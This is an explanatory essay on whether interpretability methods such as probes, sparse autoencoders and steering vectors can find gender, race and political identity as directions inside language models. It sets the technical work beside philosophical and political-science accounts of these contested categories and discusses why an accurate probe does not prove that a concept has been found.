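# Can gender, race and political identity be located as directions inside language models?

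## What does it mean to look for a social category inside a language model?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. To make its predictions, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. Some researchers look for social categories, asking whether and how the numbers represent a person's gender, race or political identity.

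Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran 190,491 tweets by sitting members of the US Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta whose internals anyone can inspect. Tam then searched the model's internal numbers for a pattern that separates Republican from Democratic text. When tweets were scored by how well they matched one such pattern, a random Republican tweet ranked above a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time (an AUROC of 0.945, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When Tam shifted the model's internal numbers along this pattern while it was writing, some of its answers on contested policies changed sides.

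What Tam found depends partly on what a Republican is. A Republican might be someone who belongs to the party, holds certain views, feels loyal to the party or talks a certain way. Members of Congress usually fit all of these descriptions, but ordinary voters often fit only some, and people disagree about which ones count. They also disagree about what makes someone a woman or a man, or Black or white. If competent speakers cannot settle where a category begins and ends, it is hard to say what a pattern in a model's numbers would have to match to count as a pattern for that category.

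### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, or vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. At each position, a layer computes a result from the current vector and those at earlier positions, then adds it to the current vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer.

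Information in such a model flows only forwards through the text. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar", the model cannot yet distinguish the two senses, because the words that distinguish them come later. Researchers who want a score for a whole tweet therefore often read the activation at its last token.

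A category may show up as a direction across the 4,096 numbers, even if no single number is dedicated to it. A direction is a vector w that gives every activation h a score. The score is the dot product, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The calculation works the same way with two numbers as with 4,096. If the direction were (0.6, 0.8), a tweet with activation (2, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and a tweet with activation (−1, −0.5) would score −1. With a cut-off at zero, the first tweet would be classified as Republican and the second as Democratic.

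### Finding, erasing and steering

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations of the texts with the label, average those without it, and subtract:

w = mean(h with label) − mean(h without label)

Another method, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. It picks the w of length 1 that maximises the sum of (w · (h − mean(h)))² over the set. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, applies it only to texts that contain the concept. The drawback is that Republican tweets, for example, may well differ most in length or topic, so the method could find a direction for one of those instead of party.

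Tam relied on a logistic-regression probe. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from activations, and this one models the probability of the label as

P(label | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts w and the constant b until the labels in the training data come out as probable as possible.

These methods can give quite different directions from the same data. For example, the first number in an activation might be the author's party (+1 or −1) plus a topic effect that varies widely between tweets, and the second number might be the topic effect alone. If both parties tweet about the same topics, their averages differ only in the first number, so the difference of means points along (1, 0), and scores along it vary widely with topic. A probe does better with (1, −1), which uses the second number to subtract the topic effect and leave the party, even though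 that number contains no information about party.

Correlated noise may explain a gap in Tam's results. At the same layer, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.945 and the difference of means reached only 0.715. Tam interprets the gap as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. That may be right, but the probe is also a single vector, so its higher score is not evidence that several dimensions are needed.

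Erasing a direction means subtracting from each activation its component along w. If w has length 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (h · w) w

In the two-number example, (2, 1) becomes (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero along w. Researchers call this ablation when they do it while the model is running. Concept erasure aims to transform the activations so that a classifier can no longer predict the label from them, which may require more than removing one direction.

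Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

h′ = h + αw

With α = 3, the activation (2, 1) becomes (3.8, 3.4) and its score rises from 2 to 5. A negative α lowers the score. A direction that works well for a probe may steer badly. In the toy example with party and topic, adding (1, −1) would change the topic number as well as the party number. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a direct test that compared a continuous family of directions at a fixed level of side effects. The best direction for predicting a concept was not the best one for steering it. Steering is also not always the most effective way to change what a model writes. When Wu and colleagues tried the available methods on two of Google's Gemma models, a plain instruction in the prompt worked better than all of them, although difference of means was among the best at detecting concepts.

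Each of these recipes starts from texts that somebody has already sorted. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder computes how strongly each entry is present, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

z = f(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

Here f sets weak values to zero, and each column of D is a direction, which researchers call a feature. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀. The first term measures the error in reconstructing h, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the number of active features. In practice, researchers use various substitutes for this penalty. Tam's SAEs had 32,768 features each and allowed at most 64 to be active at once.

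A person or another model then looks at the texts on which a feature is active and names it, so human judgement about categories enters at the end. The dictionary is also incomplete. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. They add that the features an SAE finds depend on its training data.

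SAEs did poorly in the AxBench comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen later used labelled data to choose and name the features, which brought SAE steering close to the level of a standard fine-tuning method, though still below prompting.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of this work is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of the hypothesis. It can mean that the differences between paired words all lie along one line, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others.

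Gender has been the standard example since 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues reported that in a network's word vectors "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". It is a convenient example because English has many pairs of common words that seem to differ only in gender. English has hardly any such pairs for party or race. It has no single word for a senator of a particular party, for instance. Even for word pairs, the arithmetic was less reliable than its reputation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one.

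In a modern model the word pairs matter for a more exact reason. At its last step the model gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to exp(h · u(y)), where h is the final activation and u(y) is a vector belonging to that word. It follows that

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

The difference between the vectors for two words, such as "king" and "queen", is a direction that measures which word is more likely to come next. If the differences for all such pairs point the same way, one direction can measure this for every pair. Park and colleagues also prove that, under their definitions, there is a matching vector that raises the odds of "queen" over "king" when added to h, without changing the odds for unrelated choices, such as French or English.

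Researchers tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, an earlier Meta model, to see whether the word pairs for each concept shared a direction. For all but one concept, the pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its parts. When the researchers added the male-to-female vector to the model's internal representation of "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word. When they added more of the vector, "king" dropped out of the top five.

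This is good evidence about paired words, but it is easy to read too much into it. Park and colleagues define a concept as a factor that can vary in isolation. Swapping "king" for "queen" fits that definition, but whether a person's gender or race could change with everything else held fixed is disputed. Lee and colleagues point out that another well-known study, by Templeton and colleagues, used "gender" differently, for bias in sentences about people such as nurses. They also note that the proofs cover only a model's last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. The proofs therefore don't cover Tam's direction, which is at layer 18 of 32.

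By 2025 few researchers could defend the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a direction. Sharkey and colleagues report that it is false for some models, and that the success of probes and steering supports a weaker form, that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues reply that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, since a defender can always say that a counterexample was not among the "some". They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim, which would replace the general hypothesis with many narrow ones that evidence could refute. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of different claims. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a model can hold as directions, and still read off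 linearly, can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, so limited capacity is not an objection to the hypothesis.

Some features need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, which is two-dimensional and so can't be captured by a single direction. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate with days and months.

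Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between two days on the circle represent times between them, such as a late hour on Monday. Stating a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation further around had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. The days behaved like seven separate states. The same could be true of social categories. The midpoint between the average Democratic tweet and the average Republican tweet may not correspond to how the model represents a moderate or anyone else.

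Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, observe that a direction suits a binary concept with a natural contrast, such as male and female, but that many concepts have no such contrast. They represent a concept with several values as a polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners are the values. A racial classification with five or six groups looks more like this case, so researchers who report one direction for it must first choose which groups to contrast.

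### Four different claims

"The model has a direction for gender" can mean any of the following:

1. A classifier can predict the label from the activations.
2. The model uses that information when it produces its output.
3. One direction carries the information.
4. The direction represents the category itself.

A high probe score shows that the label can be predicted from the model's activations for the texts in the test, but not that the model uses this information. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on information that has no effect on what the model writes, just as handwriting might reveal a pupil's age to a teacher who never takes age into account.

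Showing that a model uses a direction requires interventions such as ablation and steering, and these need some care. Tam's steering pushed the activation by 15–30% of its length, which may put the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. In that case, a changed answer shows only that the model can respond to the direction, not that it normally relies on it.

A model might use information about a social category that is spread over a plane or a larger subspace (the set of all combinations of several directions) rather than carried by a single direction. One test is to remove, or ablate, the direction and see what remains. In Tam's experiments, some answers kept a partisan lean after ablation, and Tam lists further partisan dimensions as one possible reason.

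The claim about the category itself is different because it concerns what the direction represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, here the direction, from its content, which is what the direction stands for. Probing and steering mostly locate vehicles. Tam's direction could stand for party membership, conservative opinion or the house style of congressional press offices, since any of these would separate the tweets. Tam concedes that the probe "defines the partisanship concept operationally", as whatever tells the two sets of tweets apart.

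Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that part of a model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. The last criterion is hard to apply to contested categories because identifying a mistake requires a standard of correctness. For a senator's tweet, the public record of party affiliation provides one. But if a voter backs Republicans at every election, rejects the label and belongs to no party, nobody can say whether a direction has misclassified them without first defining "Republican".

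## What do philosophers think gender, race and political identity are?

Philosophers and political scientists have proposed definitions that would settle cases like this voter's, but they conflict. Someone who counts as a woman, Black or conservative under one definition may not under another.

Much of the argument is about whether these categories are social kinds, meaning categories whose nature depends at least partly on social practices, relations or attitudes. Wife, firefighter and shoplifter are clear examples. Nobody could be a wife in a world without marriage. Philosophers also call such categories socially constructed, but socially constructed things can still be real. Bach (2016), in *Social Categories are Natural Kinds, not Objective Types*, points out that people invented red fedoras, but the hats would still weigh down their hooks if every human vanished. A category can also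 matter greatly to a society without being a social kind. Byrne, in *Are Women Adult Human Females?*, gives the example of peacocks, which are important in Hindu mythology but are still a biological category.

Some of the disagreement arises because philosophers are answering different questions. They may ask what people's ordinary concept of gender is, what people's talk about gender refers to, or what concept would serve people best. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, mainly asks which concepts would serve best, an approach philosophers now call ameliorative. She wants to help feminists and antiracists explain injustice, and she is willing to use other words if someone insists on keeping "woman" and "race" for something else.

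### Gender

Haslanger defines gender by social position. On her account, S is a woman if and only if:

1. people regularly observe or imagine that S has bodily features which they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction;
2. the dominant ideology of S's society marks someone with these features as suited to certain social positions, which are in fact subordinate; and
3. meeting conditions 1 and 2 contributes to S's systematic subordination in some respect, such as economically or legally.

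Haslanger defines a man as someone who meets the matching conditions for a male's role and for privilege. Both definitions are abstract so that they can cover very different lives. A Chinese woman of the 1790s and an American woman of the 1990s may share only the disadvantage that came from their assumed sex. Haslanger also gives a version for particular contexts, because someone who is a man by the general definition may not function as one everywhere. Her example is a Black man whom the police single out for violence as a Black male.

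Under Haslanger's definition, a female whom nobody subordinates is not a woman. Haslanger accepts this, and hopes for a day when there are females but no more women. To many people, it will sound as if she is no longer talking about what they mean by "woman". In *Essence, Identity, and the Concept of Woman*, Stoljar (1995) had already raised this problem against a similar definition by the legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon, arguing that it would be implausible to conclude that a society with no obvious sexual subordination had no women.

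In *Amelioration and Inclusion*, Jenkins (2016) raises a different objection, that Haslanger's definition leaves out many trans women (people categorised as male at birth who later came to identify as women). Jenkins considers four situations. A trans woman may keep her identity private, so that everyone takes her for a man. She may present as a woman but have people see her as a man pretending to be one. People may accept her as a woman because they believe she has female bodily features. Or they may accept her regardless of her body, as often happens in trans communities. Only in the third situation can she meet all three of Haslanger's conditions.

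A defender of Haslanger can reply that describing an oppressive system is different from endorsing it, and that leaving out some trans women is part of what is wrong with the system. Jenkins finds this reply inadequate because Haslanger treats social position as the core of gender and identity as secondary. Jenkins's objection assumes, without argument, that trans women are women, so philosophers who doubt this will not count the exclusion as a fault.

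The philosopher Ásta also makes gender depend on how others see a person, but drops the requirement of subordination. On this view, called conferralism, people give one another social properties, often without meaning to. Ásta compared it with rival theories in *The social construction of human kinds* and developed it in the 2018 book *Categories We Live By*. The main example is a strike in baseball. A pitch is a strike if the umpire judges that it passed through the strike zone, even if it didn't. In general, a person gains a social property in a context when people with the right authority or standing take that person to have some other property, called the base property, which they are trying to detect. The social property consists of what the person can and cannot do in that context.

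For gender, the base property changes from one context to the next. VanKammen and Rea, in *A Dilemma for Conferralism*, report that Ásta's list includes sex assignment, bodily presentation, role in preparing food and role as a sexual partner. The same person could therefore have one gender at work and another at home. Conferralism also limits the mistakes people can make. An umpire can be wrong about where the ball went, but the pitch is still a strike if the umpire calls it one.

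VanKammen and Rea ask where the umpire's authority comes from. Authority is itself a social property, so somebody must have conferred it, and somebody must have conferred authority on them. The chain cannot go back forever. If it runs in a circle, with the league drawing its authority from the players and fans it regulates, nobody in the circle had authority to begin with. If it stops at someone whose authority nobody conferred, then conferralism is not true of all social properties. One reply is that real authority grows out of people merely treating each other as having it. VanKammen and Rea answer that a conferralist must still explain why such treatment can create a status. Ásta has already accepted that the theory does not fit recessions and may not fit economic class, so another exception might be tolerable, and it would do little damage to the account of gender.

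Stoljar gives up the search for a single condition. The concept of a woman, in this account, is a cluster of four elements:

- female sex, including chromosomes and sex characteristics but also features such as gait and voice;
- experiences, such as menstrual cramps or a fear of walking alone at night;
- social roles, such as typical dress, child-rearing or being a target of oppression; and
- attributions, meaning that a person calls herself a woman and others do too.

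Stoljar suggests that three of the four are enough to make someone an exemplar, or standard case, and that anyone who resembles an exemplar closely enough is a woman. The exemplars include a trans woman without an XX chromosome pair and an intersex person whose family raised her as a girl. On this view, female sex is an essential part of the concept, although an individual woman can lack it. In *Woman*, Coliva (2026) defends the related view that "woman" is an open-ended family resemblance concept.

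The obvious difficulty is deciding how many elements are enough. Stoljar concedes that this will be controversial, and a number other than three, or a different set of exemplars, would give a different class of women. Bach adds that things can be similar in trivial ways. The things on a desk share a location, but studying some of them reveals little about the rest. Stoljar can reply that the four elements go together because, for many people, having a female sex leads to the experiences, the roles and the attributions. Bach prefers to explain the similarities historically, as biologists do with species, whose members resemble each other because they descend from a common source.

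Identity accounts start from how people understand themselves. Jenkins combines an identity account with a condensed version of Haslanger's definition, which gives gender two senses. Gender as class is a class that a society imposes on people because of their presumed sex. Gender as identity is an internal map that has formed to guide someone through the social realities typical of a gender class. Jenkins treats neither sense as more basic. On this account, a trans woman whom everyone takes for a man is a woman by identity but not by class.

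Bogardus objects that being a woman differs from identifying as a woman, whatever being a woman involves. Defining a woman as someone who identifies as a woman also risks circularity, because the definition uses the word it is meant to explain. The internal map avoids this by explaining identity through class, which does not depend on identity. It does not remove Bogardus's objection, since one can still ask why having the map should make someone a woman. Identity accounts can also leave some people out, such as those with no gender identity. Kirk-Giannini proposes that identity determines gender for people who have a gender identity, and social position determines it for everyone else.

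Byrne rejects the assumption that all these accounts share, that womanhood is at least partly social. Byrne proposes instead that, necessarily, S is a woman if and only if S is an adult human female. Byrne thinks the best evidence is that English has "doe", "mare", "hen" and "sow" for adult females of other species, so it would be astonishing if it had no such word for humans. Byrne also points to role reversals, such as the French short film *Majorité Opprimée*, in which males push the prams and females harass them in the street. Viewers take the film to be about men in women's usual position, not about males who have become women. Finally, Mitochondrial Eve is the most recent common ancestor of all living humans through the female line, and people readily call her a woman though they know almost nothing about her life.

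These cases count against Haslanger's definition as a description of ordinary usage, but describing usage was not her main aim. Byrne acknowledges that a proposal to revise the meaning of "woman" does not conflict with a claim about what women are. *Not the Social Kind* goes further and argues that philosophers were wrong to agree that womanhood is social at all.

Dembroff, in *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender*, accuses Byrne of choosing examples that fit his view. Newspapers, laws and whole communities also use "woman" in ways that include trans women, which suggests that the word has several meanings or that its meaning shifts with context. Byrne answers that people can misapply words and that the philosophical debate concerns the dominant meaning. Dembroff thinks this begs the question. Both could be partly right. If "woman" has several meanings, "adult human female" may be one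 of them, and the argument is then about which meaning should count in a given setting. Heartsilver (2021), in *Deflating Byrne's "Are Women Adult Human Females?"*, argues that Byrne's arguments give no reason to doubt that trans women are women, although many readers assume they do.

### Race

Haslanger's account of race has the same structure as her account of gender. A group is a race in a given context if people take its members' bodily features as evidence of ancestry in a certain region, those features justify a higher or lower social position under the local ideology, and this helps keep the members in that position. By this definition, Italians, Germans and the Irish were once races in the United States but no longer are. Who counts as Black also differs between Brazil and the United States.

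Charles Mills, in *"But What Are You Really?"* (1998), gave a constructionist account that focuses more on individuals. He listed seven criteria that people use to decide someone's race: bodily appearance, ancestry, awareness of one's own ancestry, public awareness of it, culture, experience and self-identification. These criteria usually give the same result, but they conflict for someone who looks white, has a Black grandparent and keeps it secret. Under the old American "one-drop" rule, ancestry decided such cases, so a person could be sincerely mistaken about their own race. Mills thought that humans created race, but that individuals cannot change theirs just by deciding to.

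Critics often object that Haslanger's version makes inequality part of what race is. On her account, if Black and white Americans became fully equal, they would no longer be races, which is not what most people hope for when they hope for racial equality. Haslanger replies that the groups could continue as ethnicities, which she defines as groups with the same kind of markers but no ranking, and this answers the objection if one accepts her definitions.

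Sceptics think there are no races. In *In My Father's House* (1992), Kwame Anthony Appiah argued that people have expected race to link visible features to inherited character, ability and culture, and that no human groups fit that description. Naomi Zack reached a similar conclusion in *Philosophy of Science and Race* (2002) after examining geographical origin, visible traits, genes and family lines as possible foundations for race. Constructionists object that discrimination has real victims, and that it is hard to say who they are without referring to races. Appiah replied in later work that people have racial identities, which form around labels and affect their lives even if nothing biological matches the labels. Sceptics who accept this agree with constructionists about the biology and the effects of the labels, but disagree over whether to call the result "race".

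Michael Hardimon thinks that sceptics about race ask too much of the concept. In *Rethinking Race* (2017), he defended a minimal version, in which a race is a group that differs from others in its pattern of visible physical features, shares a common ancestry and comes from a distinctive geographical area. He leaves character, ability and rank out of the definition. Joshua Glasgow and Jonathan Woodward require even less. Bach reports that they consider groups in which certain visible features are disproportionately common to be real in the same modest sense as the things around a tree, but not a natural or scientific kind.

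In *A Radical Solution to the Race Problem* (2014), Quayshawn Spencer argued that one common American use of "race" follows the five groups in the federal government's 1997 standards, and that these groups match five populations that geneticists have found. The genetic evidence came from Noah Rosenberg and colleagues (2002), who analysed 377 genetic markers in 1,056 people from 52 populations. When they set their program to sort people into five clusters, the clusters largely followed the major geographical regions.

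Critics point out that the researchers chose the number five. With six clusters, the extra one consisted mainly of the Kalash, a small group in Pakistan. Critics also note that differences between individuals within a population accounted for 93–95% of the genetic variation. Spencer can accept this, because he doesn't claim that races differ in any socially important trait. The choice of five is harder to defend because it relies on the government's list, which the government replaced in 2024 with seven categories that combine race and ethnicity. Spencer limits his theory to one way of talking about race, and Haslanger has since granted that he identified one legitimate way of understanding it.

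### Political identity

Philosophers have written much less about what makes someone a conservative or a Democrat than about gender or race, and the main evidence comes from political science. Party membership is simple to determine where parties keep lists. The dispute is over whether being on the left or the right means having a certain system of beliefs or being attached to a certain group.

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse asked how far a person's opinion on one issue predicts that person's opinions on others. He used interviews from 1956 in which Americans explained what they liked and disliked about the parties. Only about 2.5% relied on an abstract idea such as liberalism or conservatism, and another 9% mentioned one without making much use of it, while 42% talked about which groups a party would help or hurt. When interviewers returned in 1958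 and 1960, many people gave different answers on policy, in ways that looked random, but their party loyalties had hardly changed. Among candidates for Congress, opinions on one issue predicted opinions on others far better than they did among the public, so findings from congressional tweets, such as those Tam used, may not apply to ordinary voters.

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder replied in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) that Converse had mistaken measurement error for a lack of beliefs. A single survey question measures a person's opinion imprecisely. When they averaged many questions on related issues, people's positions became much more stable, nearly as stable as party loyalty. This weakens the claim that most voters have no real opinions, but it doesn't show that those opinions form a single system, since a person can have steady but unrelated views on taxes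 and abortion.

In *The Myth of Left and Right* (2023), Hyrum Lewis and Verlan Lewis defend a social theory of why certain political positions go together. They argue that people join a political group for one reason or another and then adopt its other positions. They reject the essentialist theory that a single underlying value or disposition, such as a person's attitude to change, explains all the positions. They point out that American parties and movements have reversed themselves on free trade and foreign intervention while keeping the same labels. An experiment by Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) supports their view. Many Republicans became more favourable to a policy when told that Donald Trump backed it, whether the policy was conservative or liberal.

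Other researchers find more structure. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal showed that a single dimension predicts the great majority of votes in Congress, and the psychologist John Jost has collected evidence that conservatives in many samples are more resistant to change and more accepting of inequality. The congressional evidence does not decide between the theories, because loyal members of two opposing parties would produce the same pattern. Jost's evidence is a more serious problem for the social theory, but a study of 99 countries by Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto (2019) found that right-wing views on culture more often went with left-wing views on economics than with right-wing ones. An underlying disposition may well influence which side people choose, but it cannot by itself explain the combination of views that Americans call conservative.

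### Contested concepts and vague boundaries

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some disputes about definitions will never end, because the concepts are essentially contested. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and Christianity. Pennanen's *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts* lists Gallie's seven conditions. People use the concept to credit something with value, the valued thing has several parts, people can reasonably rank those parts differently, and the concept can change with circumstances. The concept's users also know that others dispute their usage, they all accept some original exemplar, and their competition helps to maintain or improve on what the exemplar achieved.

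Gallie imagined a bowling championship with no judges. Some spectators value speed most, others direction or spin, and the title goes to the team with the most supporters. Supporters of a losing team can admit that they are outnumbered and still believe that their team plays best and deserves to be champion.

In *WOMAN*, Mohan (2023) argues that the concept of a woman is contested in this way. Mohan relies on the first four conditions because other scholars regard the last three as facts about how people argue. Being a woman has several aspects, including identity and exposure to discrimination, and people differ over which matters most. The concept has changed over time. It also carries value, because for Haslanger it marks an injustice, and on Jenkins's account being recognised by others as a woman can matter deeply to a person.

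The value condition is the weakest part of the argument. Pennanen reads Gallie as having in mind an achievement that everyone admires, like democracy, but being a woman is not an achievement. Another problem is that if Byrne and Jenkins mean different things by "woman", they may be using two concepts rather than disagreeing about one. Gallie's answer was that a shared exemplar keeps both sides on the same concept. Mohan doubts that all sides would agree on an exemplar, and suggests that the purposes a concept serves keep them on the same subject instead. Purposes can also settle which definition to use in a particular case. A study of discrimination may need a definition based on how others treat people, even if that definition would be wrong for deciding how to address someone.

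A disputed definition is different from a vague boundary. Two people can both define women as adult human females and still be unsure whether a particular 17-year-old is an adult. Dembroff makes this point against Byrne, and Stoljar makes a similar one about intersex bodies and the word "female". A sharper line could settle such cases because people already agree on the definition. But a trans woman whom everyone takes for a man is clearly not a woman by Haslanger's definition and clearly is one by Jenkins's definition of identity, so drawing a sharper line within either definition would not resolve the disagreement. Likewise, a voter who holds conservative opinions but feels loyal to the Democrats has a different political identity depending on whether it is defined by opinions or by loyalty.

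A concept can have both problems, and a single number may not show which one is present. If half of a group of annotators label someone a conservative, the annotators may all have been unsure, or they may have been quite certain but used two different definitions.

### Where the accounts differ

The accounts differ on whether membership depends on what a person is like (intrinsic) or on how the person stands in relation to others (relational). They also differ on whether one definition fits every context and whether a person's membership can change with time and place.

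| Account | Intrinsic or relational? | One definition for all contexts? | Does membership vary with time and place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender as social position | Relational | Yes, but very abstract | Yes |
| Gender as a conferred status | Relational | No, the base property changes | Yes, even within a day |
| Gender as a cluster | Both | One cluster, but no fixed set of required features | Partly, through roles and attributions |
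| Gender as class and identity | Class is relational, identity mostly psychological | No, there are two definitions | Class does, identity much less |
| Woman as adult human female | Intrinsic | Yes | No, apart from growing up |
| Race as social position | Relational | Yes, but very abstract | Yes |
| Race scepticism | Neither, as there are no races | No definition succeeds | Only the labels vary |
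| Race as ancestry or population | Relational, but to ancestors | Yes for Hardimon, no for Spencer | No, though official labels do |
| Left and right as a belief system | Intrinsic | Yes, if there is an essence | Only if the person's outlook changes |
| Left and right as a group attachment | Relational | No, the content changes | Yes |

The distinction between intrinsic and relational properties differs from the distinction between biological and social ones. Ancestry, for example, is a relation to other people, but no change in society can alter who someone's ancestors were.

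Philosophers disagree about the race of a woman whom people treat as white in Brazil and as Black in the United States. On Haslanger's account, travelling between the two countries can change her race, provided that both societies rank the groups. On Hardimon's account her race stays the same, and on Zack's she has no race in either country. A language model might detect no difference between her writing from before and after the journey.

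## Does an accurate probe show that a category has been found?

A probe could predict the labels perfectly while measuring a mixture of the category and something else. This could happen even if everyone agreed on what makes someone a Republican or a woman, and a researcher had labelled every text correctly.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with a small piece of arithmetic. Let T be the target, the property that a score is supposed to track. Let N be a nuisance, an attribute distinct from the target but correlated with it. Both are either 0 or 1. Now compare two scores:

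s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

For biographies of surgeons and nurses, T could be 1 for nurses and N could be 1 for women. With α = 0.5, s₂ gives a male surgeon 0, a female surgeon 0.5, a male nurse 1 and a female nurse 1.5. Every nurse ranks above every surgeon, so s₂ has an AUROC of 1, like s₁. But if someone changes "he" to "she" throughout a surgeon's biography, s₁ stays at 0 and s₂ rises to 0.5. A test of how well the scores separate nurses from surgeons cannot show this difference.

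Psychologists and social scientists treat this as a problem of construct validity, the evidence that a measurement tracks the concept it is said to measure. A mathematics test full of long word problems also measures reading. To find out how much, researchers can compare pupils who are equally good at mathematics and see whether the better readers score higher, which provides discriminant evidence. Convergent evidence comes from agreement with other measures of the same thing. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, argue that language researchers often gather neither kind of evidence and simply rename a distance between two vectors "novelty" or "bias". They recommend defining the concept first, listing other factors likely to affect the measure, and testing it on clear and borderline examples that experts agree about.

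Researchers can disagree about which traits should affect a score for a social category. If a woman is an adult human female, as Byrne holds, then a gender score should not depend on whether someone raises children or works as a nurse. On Stoljar's cluster account, social roles are part of the concept, so a score that responds to them may be working properly. Similarly, opinions on tax should affect a measure of ideology but not a measure of party membership. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition of the category before they can test whether a score tracks something else.

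### Earlier warnings about probes

The first widely used check on probes dealt with a simpler worry, that a probe might learn a task by itself without much help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they invented a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog", for example, would always have the same meaningless tag wherever it occurred. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them. They then defined

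selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with an extra layer reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random tags. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo encodes, since it could learn almost any labelling of the words. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though even the linear one memorised many of the random tags.

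A similar control for Tam's congressional tweets would assign each member one random party for all of their tweets. If a probe could predict these random parties from new tweets, it would be recognising individual authors.

Researchers still use selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability methods, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That claim is too strong, because although control tasks detect memorisation, a score that mixes occupation with gender would predict random labels just as poorly as a pure occupation score, so both would look equally selective.

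Even an accurate probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, an early model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until no linear probe could do better than always giving the same answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

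Removing information about detailed parts of speech cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%, so most of the further damage seems to come from losing the grammatical information. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the same answer, but removing that information left word prediction at 94%. BERT evidently did not need it at that point in its computation. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal, although with only six, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

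*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports something similar in three newer models. Ablating the directions that scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, even though 0.632 was significantly better than chance. Ablating the one that scored 0.778 reduced the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but the 0.632 result shows that a statistically significant probe can find a direction that makes no measurable difference.

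Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) came closest to Klein's problem in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They proved that a probe may use an attribute correlated with its target even when the target's own features are enough to classify every example correctly.

Four invented people are enough to see why. Each has a gender feature, positive for women, and a profession feature, positive for professions in which women are common:

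- a woman at (1, 1);
- a man at (−1, −1);
- a woman in a mostly male profession at (3, −1); and
- a man in a mostly female profession at (−3, 1).

The gender feature alone sorts the four people perfectly. But many training methods, including the one in the proof, produce the direction that keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the boundary. Along (1, 0), which is pure gender, the closest people are 1 away from the boundary. Along (0.71, 0.71), which weights gender and profession equally, all four are about 1.41 away. The training method therefore yields the mixed direction, although it is no more accurate than gender alone.

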